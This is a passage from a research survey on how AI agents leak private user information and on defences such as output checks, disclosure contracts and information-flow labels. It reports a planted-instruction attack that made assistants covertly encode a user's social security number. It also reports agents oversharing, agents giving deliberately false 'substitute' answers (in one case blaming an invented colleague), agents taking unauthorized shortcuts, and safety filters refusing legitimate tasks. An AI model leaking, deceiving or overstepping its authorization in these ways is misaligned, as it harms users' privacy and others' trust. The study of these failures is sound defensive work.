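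An agent told not to mention something still has it in its context. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to write descriptions that avoided a given concept, for example to describe an arctic scene without mentioning a white bear. The model never named the forbidden concept. But simple classifiers could detect it in the model's internal activity, and the descriptions were slightly closer to it in meaning than descriptions from prompts that never mentioned it.

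### Practical requests that hint at a fact

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an ordinary recipient could guess about a user from an agent's reply. Five models answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel for invented users. Each user's memory included records that pointed to one private fact, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. A separate model then read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the user. The study scored only tasks that the agent could complete without using the private fact.

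The table shows results from tests in which the instructions warned against oversharing. A fact counts as named or guessed if this happened for at least one of five replies. The researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses for users without the private records.

| Model | Reply named the fact | First guess correct | One of three guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
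| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Many hints came from help that nobody requested. In one example, the agent asked a work travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without mentioning the supplies.

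Some of these hints are fairly obvious. The second column counts only replies that contain a word from a fixed list, such as "diabetes", so a reply that mentions insulin does not count as naming the illness. A careful judge would catch many of the leaks this word search missed.

Deleting the name of the condition from the user's records made almost no difference. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate for first guesses was 21.0% with the names and 20.6% without them, because a tax record that lists insulin is enough to influence the reply. A redaction tool that removes only the diagnosis would not solve this problem.

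Someone who contacts the agent repeatedly can learn more. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that an outsider could work out parts of a user's hidden profile from the agent's ordinary choices, even when defences screened its replies.

### Stories written around a secret word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether models could keep a single word out of their writing. They gave a model a secret word such as "violin", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story on any subject. A second model, usually another copy of the first, then read two stories written with different secrets and chose which had been written with "violin" as the secret.

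A reader with no information would be right 50% of the time. Some models tended to pick whichever story came first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. A reader who always picked the first story would then score exactly 50%. A score far below 50% also reveals information, because anyone who knows that the reader is usually wrong can reverse its answers, turning a score of 25% into 75%.

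The secret word never appeared in any story. The table shows how often the reader chose correctly when the writer had instructions not to reveal the word, and when it had stricter instructions to avoid every theme and image connected with it.

| Model | Told not to reveal | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
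| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Under the milder order, most models wrote stories that hinted at the secret word. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 described an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Under the stricter order, every model except DeepSeek V3.2 clearly steered its stories away from the word. When the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. The story seemed so unlike patience that the reader usually chose the other word.

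In the oddest example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories under the stricter order in a lighthouse, but wrote about a hospital waiting room when the secret was "lighthouse". Someone who had seen the other stories could have identified the secret from the missing lighthouse.

The stricter order still gave some protection. When the reader had to name the word without options, it succeeded within 20 guesses for 45 of 210 stories under the milder order and 2 of 210 under the stricter one. A reader also has to know which order the writer received before deciding whether to reverse an answer.

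These results have several limits. All the readers were models, and the researchers did not formally test people. Each model's 420 comparisons came from pairing the same 15 stories in different ways, so one obvious story could affect many of them. The words were also fairly distinctive. With randomly chosen common nouns, scores for the first four models in the table fell to between 60% and 70%.

For a secret to show, the agent also needs room to choose what it writes. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 clearly leaked its secrets. A restaurant booking with only a name, a time and a party size leaves little room for a theme.

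### Numbers recovered from harmless answers

A trained program can find patterns that an ordinary reader would miss. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave each of eight commercial models a random number and told it to keep the number secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then asked harmless questions and trained smaller models, called decoders, to work out the number from the answers.

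The best decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% for guessing. For eight-digit secrets, the best decoder recovered 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked only some shorter secrets, and the researchers report no recovery above chance for four digits or more.

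These are best cases, because the researchers chose the most revealing type of question for each model and secret length. The models leaked most when asked for many numbers, and they leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets in open-ended writing and conversation.

The patterns also appear outside the numbers. In a separate test with single-digit secrets and real users' requests, the researchers deleted every digit from the answers, so a judge looking for the secret would have found nothing. A decoder that used only the remaining text still identified Opus's secret in 61.3% of 80 cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

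### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of this leakage to suppression, a model's avoidance of the value it has to protect. For a secret with N digits, they measure it as:

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10^−N

P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the N-digit numbers the model writes, and 10^−N is how often it would appear if every number were equally likely. Suppose the secret is 42 and someone asks the model for random numbers from 00 to 99. An unbiased source would produce 42 in 1% of cases. If the model produces it in 0.2% of cases, suppression is 0.8, and if the model never produces it, suppression is 1.

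In 1,000 random numbers drawn from 100 equally likely values, the chance that 42 never appears is about 0.004% (0.99^1000). If 42 is the secret and an agent avoids writing it, an observer could therefore identify it as the missing number. Real models write some numbers more often than others, so the observer first has to learn what each model normally writes.

The secret's absence from the output explains the four-digit results less easily, because a list of 1,000 random four-digit numbers would miss any particular one about 90% of the time. The first digits of long secrets were the easiest to recover, so the models probably also changed how often they wrote numbers that resembled the secret.

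Telling an agent more firmly to keep a secret can backfire, because suppressing the secret can make it easier to recover from the agent's answers. The researchers trained decoders on answers given under a standard confidentiality instruction, then tested them on answers given under differently worded instructions. The table shows the share of digits the decoders recovered from two-digit secrets, where guessing would give 0.1.

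| Model | One-line request | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.054 | 0.433 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.170 | 0.420 | 0.618 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.013 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.241 | 0.231 | 0.296 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The one-line request was to keep the number private. The long policy prohibited writing, paraphrasing, encoding or confirming it. Opus avoided the number much more under the long policy, which gave the decoder a stronger pattern to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided it almost completely under every wording, so its results barely changed.

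Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because a decoder trained on one wording might do badly on another even if the answers still contain information about the secret. This could explain some of the low scores for the one-line request, but not why the long policy produced higher scores than the wording used in training. The comparison also used only ten test secrets and one run.

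*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of wording. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B one of four PINs or no PIN, and asked it for a list of random numbers. Under a simple secrecy instruction, an observer with a copy of the model could identify the correct case out of the five 79.2% of the time. When the instruction warned that someone would check the output for leaks, this fell to 44.0%, still above the 20% expected from guessing. The method could use any change in the model's probabilities, whether towards the secret or away from it, which may be why suppression mattered less.

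A developer therefore can't rely on either strong or casual wording to prevent this kind of leak. Casual wording also has a drawback, because Dong and colleagues found that agents openly disclosed fewer customer details when the ban was more explicit. People may face a similar problem. In *Can you keep a secret?*, an experiment on conversation, speakers were most likely to reveal confidential information when the researchers had both told and paid them not to.

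### Larger and more capable models

Larger models often leak more this way. In Holtzman and West's story test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed no detectable leakage, and a Gemma model with 4 billion scored 59%. Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion all scored 83% or 84%. The researchers suggest that larger models pay closer attention to their instructions and write more varied stories, so a secret has more chances to influence the stories.

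Earlier work on semantic leakage fits this explanation. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest put a tree in the yard whatever colour the house was, so readers could not infer the colour from its answer. But the model with 3 billion parameters often leaked more than the one with 7 billion, so leakage did not rise steadily with size.

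Training can also increase leakage. Fairoze and colleagues measured a decoder's remaining uncertainty about two-digit secrets at several stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B Think. Without any leakage, the uncertainty would be 6.64 bits, equivalent to 100 equally likely values. It was 2.91 bits (about 7.5 values) before the model learned to follow instructions and 1.37 bits (about 2.6 values) at the end of training.

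The comparison between commercial models is weaker evidence. The data show that models with higher public ratings write less varied numbers, but this correlation depends heavily on two of the eight models. The correlation between suppression and leakage is much stronger (0.95), but it comes mainly from the gap between models that leak and models that resist. Among the models that leak, suppression doesn't reliably predict which ones leak more. For example, Opus suppressed two-digit secrets less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

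Small models can also reveal secrets this way. Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly from Qwen3-8B, using about 20 lists of numbers for each PIN, after removing every list that contained the PIN or a close variant. Their observer had the model's weights, which anyone can download, and so could detect much weaker patterns than a reader who has only the text. When they asked the model for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists hardly varied and PIN recovery fell to chance.

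### Which threats are practical

The most practical threat is that a recipient will draw an obvious conclusion from a helpful request. For example, a colleague who books the hotel may guess the illness without trying to. This takes only one message and no training or technical skill.

Decoders are less of a threat to ordinary personal facts. Fairoze and colleagues tested one on 15 facts about a single invented user from CIMemories, Mireshghallah and colleagues' test of remembered facts. Opus wrote routine messages with a random selection of the facts in its context, and the decoder had to tell whether a particular fact had been in that context. The decoder's advantage, its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for an ordinary language-model judge that looked for facts stated in the text.

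The decoder detected 63.8% of the facts that were present and had a false alarm rate of 31.9%. If half of all users have a certain condition, a positive result is right two times in three. If only 1% have it, a positive result raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. That increase could matter to a company that screens millions of messages, but a positive result is weak evidence about any one person.

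Some of the detected facts were also stated in the output. One email mentioned the days of leave the user had taken to attend court, and both the decoder and the judge detected this. Only the decoder detected that the context also included two books about adoption, which the email did not discuss. Because the test checked for facts that were already known, it did not show that a decoder could discover unknown ones.

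Short secret codes are at greater risk, but an attacker has to meet several conditions:

- The attacker must know which model the assistant uses and how long the code is.
- Training the decoder takes many answers. For four-digit secrets and Opus, the researchers' most effective method used 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. The attacker can then use the decoder against any assistant that runs on the same model.
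- The assistant must answer the attacker's questions, and the answers must leave room for variation.
- The instructions must single out the code for protection. When the context contained other numbers of the same length, the decoders recovered only the protected one.

Some models leak a secret less often when it is mixed in with other information. Moving a two-digit secret from an explicit instruction into a personal file with many other numbers reduced exact recovery from 37.9% to 2.9% for Opus and from 48.8% to 1.1% for GPT-5.4, but it remained at about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody has yet shown that this recovery method works on a long password or a secret written in ordinary language.

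An attacker who can plant instructions may be able to make an agent encode a secret in its output, instead of having to read accidental patterns. Fairoze and colleagues did this with a personal assistant, which encoded its user's social security number in its replies. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though neither model revealed it when asked directly. Opus also wrote the number openly in almost every trial, so a simple search for it could have stopped most of those replies. The same search would have found nothing in Gemini's replies, because Gemini never wrote the number openly.

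## Checking what an agent sends instead of what it sees

A search for a social security number is a simple output check. More elaborate checks let the agent read whatever might help with the task, then inspect each form, message or tool call before it goes out. Some delete private content, some rewrite it, and others allow only what a contract or a label permits. The booking assistant could then read the doctor's whole letter and learn about the nut allergy, while a separate program stops the diagnosis from reaching the restaurant.

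### Deleting what the user did not provide

Cheong and colleagues call their check submission-time verification. After the agent fills in a form, a second language model, GPT-5.5, receives the answers and the summary the user authorized. It identifies the required fields from the web page's code, then clears every optional field whose content does not follow from the summary.

The researchers tested this on their nudging forms with an item missing from the summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed the four forms ten times. The average over-disclosure score fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for other people's details fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task success stayed at 65%.

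The check could not have lowered task success, which depends only on the required fields, because it never changes those fields. The remaining disclosures got through because they were in those fields. In the job application's required field for professional experience, for example, GPT-5.4 included an employer and a job title that were not in the summary. The check could not remove them without risking a rejected form.

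A website also decides which fields are required, so a site that wants more data could require more of them. Both versions of the test forms had the same required fields, so the results don't show how well the check would work on such a site.

The check can also delete something useful. Suppose the user's note leaves out the allergy, but the assistant finds it in the doctor's letter and enters it in an optional box for special requests. The check clears the box because the allergy is not in the note. If the box were required, the check would leave the allergy in place, but it would also leave the diagnosis if the assistant entered it there.

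### Rewriting tool calls

Deleting a whole field is often unnecessary, because a less exact value would do. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist. The agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital, although the service needs only the city. ToolMinimize intercepts such calls and can remove a value, make it more general, replace it with a dummy value in the same format, or shorten it, for example by rounding map coordinates.

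To measure the improvement, the researchers give each call a privacy cost, which adds up S · E · N over the sensitive items in it:

- S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4;
- E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement;
- N is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does.

In the weather example, the hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode each have a sensitivity of 3. With E = 1, the call scores 10. After ToolMinimize replaces all three with "New York, NY", it scores 0.

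On 307 tool calls by three older models, ToolMinimize reduced this measure by 81% to 92%. All the edited calls were still valid, meaning they kept every value the tool was supposed to need. But when the researchers ran 20 tasks to completion with mock services, only 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed an address, though a route planner needs the destination even when it is sensitive, such as a cancer clinic.

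The cost reductions also cover only the items that ToolMinimize detected. Its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a model that recognizes names raised this to 73.9%. Both versions sent the identifiers they missed unchanged. The cost is also a poor guide to the harm from a single call. It had almost no correlation with the severity ratings of three language models, although those models rated nearly every call as serious.

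Required fields were again a weak point. An email tool needs a message body, so the basic version treated everything in the body as necessary, including a mention of a recent job loss that was irrelevant to the task. Li and Xu added a language model that judges each item separately. In one test, it eliminated all the measured privacy loss from 21 emails and messages, but it took about 0.8 seconds per call, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the basic version.

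### Vaguer and false replacements

Unlike a weather service, a person who receives a vague message may ask for more. Xiao and colleagues tested this with seven models, which answered messages in 792 invented situations. Another model played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions. The agents had instructions to omit the private facts, describe them in more general terms, or replace them with something false but plausible. The researchers call the last strategy pseudonymization, but the substitute is meant to be believed, unlike a label such as PERSON-1.

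A separate model then read each conversation and guessed the private facts. An exact guess counted as 1 toward leakage, and a guess in the right category counted as 0.5. Utility measures whether the user achieved their goal and the recipient was satisfied. The combined score for a conversation is (1 − leakage) × utility. The table gives averages for the seven models.

| Strategy | Leakage | Utility | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up questions |
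|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 6.2 points |
| Omit | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 8.3 points |
| Generalize | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 11.8 points |
| Substitute | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 3.9 points |

General answers held up worst under follow-up questions. They sounded evasive, and the agents tended to give answers closer to the truth when questioned further. Substitution held up best and had the highest combined score, and the researchers conclude that it offers the best balance. But omission leaked less than substitution for all seven models, even after the follow-up questions. Substitution scored higher overall because recipients were more satisfied with the answers, and a recipient who believes a false answer will naturally be satisfied with it.

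Xiao and colleagues answer the objection that this is deception by arguing that users have a right to control what others learn about them, and that the recipient still gets everything needed to act. They compare substitution to telling a manager "I have a personal appointment" instead of mentioning therapy. The manager has to arrange cover for the absence but does not need the reason for it. They exclude medical, legal and safety-critical situations, where a false answer could do harm.

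That comparison does not support their case, because the statement is true and, by their own definitions, a generalization. They replace a job interview with a professional training session, which is false, and a manager might reasonably ask what the employee learned there.

One of their examples also breaks their rule that agents should substitute only facts about the user. In it, the user's partner asks about a named colleague who was disciplined for leaking project details. The agent replies that the partner has mixed up the names, and blames a different, invented person for a smaller mistake. If the firm employed someone with that name, the agent would have accused an innocent person. The reply still received full marks for utility and naturalness.

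The experiment therefore shows that false answers are effective at ending questions, but that doesn't justify using them. An agent can often end the questions by leaving out the reason for an absence and giving the recipient what they need, such as the dates and a plan for cover.

### Contracts for what may be passed on

Agents can often work together without sharing reasons. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe a scheduling agent that knows when its user is busy and why, while the agent that coordinates the meeting needs only a time. Deleting words such as "medical" from the calendar may not hide the reason, since a block every Thursday morning could still suggest regular treatment.

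Their system, short for Minimum-Necessary Communication, attaches a contract to each disclosure. For the meeting, the contract would state:

- the purpose, which is to schedule the meeting;
- the recipient, which is the coordinating agent;
- the permitted fields, which are whether a time is possible and which time was chosen;
- the lifetime, which is a single turn;
- where the information may go next, which is nowhere;
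- whether an agent may store it in memory, which it may not.

The application then generates several possible messages, from a full explanation to just a time. It discards those that break the contract or don't give the coordinator enough information, and sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. Another program enforces the contract afterwards, whenever an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve the information. Anything derived from the message is subject to the same limits or stricter ones.

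Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small models. They measured how much more accurately an attacker could guess the private facts after seeing the agents' internal messages in addition to the final result. This advantage was 32.6 percentage points when agents shared freely and 3.5 with contracts. Task success rose from 37.3% with free sharing to 56.7% with contracts, perhaps because models of this size work better with short, clear messages. Much of the benefit came from brevity, since agents that sent a fixed short receipt without a contract gave the attacker the same 3.5-point advantage and had a task success of 52.8%.

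The contracts made more difference after delivery. With the same wording, a system that only rewrote messages allowed 99.9% of prohibited later uses, such as forwarding or storage, while the contracts allowed 0.4%. This is expected, since rewriting a message does nothing to control its later use, but it shows how little careful wording protects a message once another agent receives it.

Some tasks have no safe short answer, because the recipient needs evidence based on the private facts. In 400 cases that included many such tasks, contracts reduced forbidden disclosures from 58.4% to 4.2%, but task success fell from 86.5% to 68.4%. A version that could also hand the private part of the work to a trusted program succeeded in 80.4% of cases and disclosed forbidden information in 1.6%.

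Someone has to write each contract, which means predicting what the recipient will need, just as filtering requires predicting what the agent will need. But mistakes in a contract are easier to notice than mistakes in a filter. An assistant that has read about the allergy can tell that a contract without a field for dietary needs is blocking something important, and can ask the user to approve an exception. It would have no reason to ask if a filter had hidden the allergy.

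### Labels that follow the data

Contracts cover particular disclosures. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a broader method, information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached as the data moves and combines with other data. A label can list who may receive an item, much like the audience rule for an assistant's memory. Before the agent sends anything, a program checks the recipient against the label.

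Language models make this difficult, because nobody can tell which of the things a model has read influenced a given sentence. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of everything that went in. If R is the set of permitted recipients, then after the agent reads an item:

R(context) becomes R(context) ∩ R(item)

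Suppose anyone may receive the user's name, the clinic and the restaurant may receive the allergy, and only the clinic may receive the diagnosis. Once the assistant has read all three, it can send information only to the clinic, so it can't even send the restaurant the user's name.

Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found in a model of such systems that usefulness falls as the number of tool calls in a task grows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each input, but this remains an open problem.

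A more developed solution is to hide labelled items from the agent until it needs them, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes as a way to keep the context's label from becoming too strict. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that use a web browser. The agent sees a placeholder instead of, say, a saved card number, and can put the placeholder into a form without reading the number. A second model, which has no tools, can answer questions about hidden content. If the agent has to read an item itself, it can reveal the item, but the label of its context then becomes stricter. When an action would break the rules, the software asks the user. This design combines an output check with some withholding.

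The researchers tested recent models on 56 ordinary tasks across 28 mock websites to measure the loss in task completion. These are the overall completion rates, calculated from their results for two groups of tasks.

| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

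The labels lowered the completion rates of three of the models by 5 to 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 improved because its provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks that involved login details or phishing messages, and hiding this material prevented some of those refusals. The completion rates depend on the user approving every legitimate request, about 1.8 per completed task. The labels also roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, and they work only if website owners label the parts of their pages.

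SPIDES blocked every attack in the test, but it would not stop an agent from oversharing through carelessness, which is the problem most tests of discretion have found. Its rules allow private data to go to any site as long as no untrusted content has influenced the agent. If the user trusts the restaurant's website, the assistant could read the diagnosis and type it into the booking form without breaking a rule.

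*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) addresses disclosure more directly with FlowSeal, a system that labels each private record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. Before a message goes to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares it with those records and returns one word, "safe" or "blocked". This model does not see the conversation, so the recipient cannot persuade it through the conversation. When requests for private facts were disguised as ordinary teamwork, agents given a detailed privacy prompt leaked 52.2% of the facts, while agents using FlowSeal leaked 0.5%.

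Tracking what the agent had read also made the check less disruptive. On harmless requests that required no private information, agents with FlowSeal succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for agents with a filter that examined only the outgoing text. The best result with a privacy prompt was 75.9%.

FlowSeal was much worse at sharing private facts when it should. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it delivered 32.7% of the requested information, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to agents asking for consent less often. But the agents still made about three-quarters as many requests as under the other defences, so that seems unlikely to fully explain the gap. A booking assistant with this check might keep the diagnosis private but often fail to mention the allergy.

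Systems that only block can also leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *APPA* (2026) instead offers the agent a permitted way to continue, and reports 64.2% to 91% utility with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

### Whether checking comes too late

The main objection to all these checks is that the model has usually read the private information before the checks run. Cheong and colleagues accept that this is true of their own method and suggest that future defences should also control which sources an agent opens.

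How much this matters depends partly on where the agent's model runs. If it runs on a company's servers, that company receives the diagnosis as soon as the agent reads the doctor's letter, even if a check later deletes it from the booking form. A check can also increase the exposure. FlowSeal's checking model receives the full text of the relevant private records, so if another company runs that model, that company receives them too.

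What an agent reads also matters if it keeps notes. An assistant that writes "user has coeliac disease, prefers early dinners" in its memory may disclose the illness weeks later in a message that no check examines. A check therefore has to cover stored notes and every other way information can leave the agent. Xu and colleagues' contracts do this for the routes their software controls.

Private information is hardest to catch when a message only hints at it, as when a request for low-sugar desserts suggests an illness. FlowSeal's checking model is told to block anything derived from a private record, which should catch more of these hints but might also block a useful request. Checking messages one at a time is unlikely to reveal a pattern that only a trained decoder can find across thousands of answers. Restricting the agent to a few fixed fields helps more than checking its messages.

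In other cases, it matters little that the agent has read the information. Suppose the assistant runs on the user's own computer, or with a company that already stores the same emails, and the software checks every outgoing message and deletes the context after the booking. The restaurant then learns only what the check lets through. The assistant can safely read the whole doctor's letter, and may find a food the user has to avoid but forgot to mention.

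## Weighing the gain from access against the harm of disclosure

Even with a good output check, somebody has to decide whether the assistant should read the doctor's letter. The letter may improve the booking, but reading it creates some risk of disclosure. Decision theory offers a way to weigh the benefit against the risk, starting from a result about when extra information can do no harm.

### When more information cannot hurt

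The statistician David Blackwell gave a general proof of this result in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One source of information is at least as informative as another if someone could reproduce the second from the first by deleting details or adding random noise, without knowing the truth. For example, a redacted file is never more informative than the original. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), any decision-maker who always picks the best action given their beliefs will do at least as well on average with the more informative source, whatever their goals.

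Suppose 10% of users are allergic to nuts, and the assistant can order an ordinary meal or a nut-free one. An ordinary meal is worth 10 points to a user without the allergy and −100 to a user with it. A nut-free meal is worth 8 points to anyone.

- Without the medical file, the assistant should order nut-free meals for everyone and earn 8 points. Ordinary meals would average −1 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100).
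- With the file, it can order a nut-free meal only for users who need one, and earn 9.8 points on average (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8).

The file is therefore worth 1.8 points per booking. Its value could never be negative for an ideal assistant, because the assistant could always ignore the file and order the nut-free meal.

Real agents make mistakes, however, and Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) prove in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that more information can hurt a decision-maker who follows a fixed, imperfect rule. If the rule depends only on the decision-maker's current beliefs, extra information is guaranteed to be harmless only if the expected loss is a concave function of those beliefs. This means that when evidence could raise or lower a belief, the average loss afterwards must never exceed the loss before.

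An assistant that orders nut-free meals only when the chance of an allergy is at least 10% breaks this condition. With no file, it orders them for everyone and earns 8 points. If it can also read old restaurant orders, and these lower the chance of an allergy to 5% for half the users and raise it to 15% for the other half, it switches the first group to ordinary meals. Those meals earn only 4.5 points on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), so the assistant's overall average falls to 6.25. An ideal assistant would still order nut-free meals for both groups, because a 5% chance is too risky, and would keep its 8 points.

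Blackwell's result also assumes that the payoff does not depend on what the decision-maker has read. This assumption fails when other people can draw the information out. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) give examples of games in which information harms the player who receives it, or even both players. A landlord who knows that an assistant has read the tenant's bank statements has a reason to question it about them, but would gain nothing by questioning one that has never seen them.

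### A rule for each item

A simple rule allows for both problems. Let G be the expected gain from letting the agent read an item, p the resulting increase in the probability of disclosure, and H the harm that disclosure would do. The agent should have access if:

G > p · H

US classification levels reflect only the harm that disclosure would cause. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed also considering the probability of disclosure by judging each transaction on its chance of compromise (Washington Times, 2004). For instance, showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving the same person a paper copy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2004) quotes the group's view that risk should be "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)". Letting an agent read an item during one task is like showing it on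 the screen, whereas letting the agent save it in long-term memory is like providing a paper copy.

The table applies the rule to the restaurant booking with invented numbers. Without a warning, the user has a 5% chance of an allergic reaction, which counts as a loss of 1,000 points, so access to the allergy information is worth 50 points. Telling the restaurant about the allergy is appropriate, so p for the allergy is the chance that the information reaches someone else.

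| What the assistant reads | G | p | H | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 50 | 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 49.95 |
| Diagnosis | 0 | 2% | 100 | 2 | −2 |
| Salary | 0 | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Doctor's letter with the allergy and diagnosis | 50 | 1% and 2% | 5 and 100 | 2.05 | 47.95 |

The letter easily passes the rule, but a perfect filter that extracted only the allergy would do slightly better. Real filters make mistakes, and one that missed the allergy in more than 4% of cases would have a net gain below the whole letter's 47.95, so the assistant should read the letter instead. With an output check that cut the chance of disclosing the diagnosis from 2% to 0.2%, the filter would be worth using only if it missed the allergy in fewer than 0.4% of cases. The developer therefore has to compare all the available arrangements, not just access with no access.

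The numbers are hard to estimate, and the gain G depends heavily on the task, as the experiments on redaction found. But the decision often doesn't require precise figures. Knowing the salary doesn't help an agent book a restaurant, so any risk of disclosure is a reason to withhold it. Sharing the allergy would still be worthwhile even if the expected harm were several hundred times larger.

### Repeated use

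If an item stays available for n tasks, each with an independent chance p of disclosing it, the chance of at least one disclosure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of disclosing an item during each booking, the chance that it does so at least once is 41% after a year of weekly bookings and 79% after three years. CIMemories showed a similar build-up in practice. The gain from access can also build up, since an allergy matters at every meal. The worst case is an item that the agent rarely needs but can always read. If the agent needs an insurance number for only one of 52 tasks, constant access helps once but risks disclosure during every task. Giving the agent the number for that task alone would keep the whole gain and reduce the risk from 41% to 1%.

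The formula's assumption of independence is doubtful. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its authorization but that also offered a tempting unauthorized shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57.1% of runs. If the runs were independent, it would have overstepped at least once in four runs on 96.6% of tasks (1 − 0.429^4). It did so on only 66.2%, because its errors, like the leaks in AgentCIScope, were concentrated in particular tasks. An average rate is thus a poor guide to the risk for a user who repeats one task.

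Copies of one model can also share a weakness, so many disclosures may happen at once. If a company could cope with a few scattered disclosures but not with a thousand in one day, it should set H higher for information it gives to every copy.

### The same tasks with different access

In *HEAMS*, a set of tests for agents' memory systems, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) measured both the gain from access and the risk of disclosure on the same 729 tasks. In each task the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off, wrote an email or chat message for an invented user. The user's stored information included some facts that were appropriate to include in the message and some that were not. One model judged whether the message was helpful, and another checked it for leaks.

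The researchers varied what the agent could read. MilaMem, their own memory system, retrieves up to ten stored entries that seem relevant. In one condition, a second model checked these entries before the agent saw them.

| What the agent could read | Helpful | Leaked something | Helpful without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from memory | 33.9% | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| Everything in context | 94.7% | 69.0% | 29.1% |
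| Entries retrieved by MilaMem | 74.9% | 57.6% | 30.9% |
| Retrieved entries that passed the check | 70.1% | 31.8% | 46.0% |

Some messages leaked even without memory, because the request itself may contain private details, the agent may guess, and the judge may be wrong.

The checking model was GPT-4o mini, which is much older than the agent. It worked from a written policy, which the paper's appendix reproduces. Under this policy:

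- the checker withholds passwords, government identifiers and complete financial credentials unless the task clearly needs the exact value;
- it passes on other sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it and the recipient may properly have it;
- relevance to the topic is not enough, and a user's request authorizes only the information and purpose it actually covers;
- if the checker is unsure, it withholds the entry.

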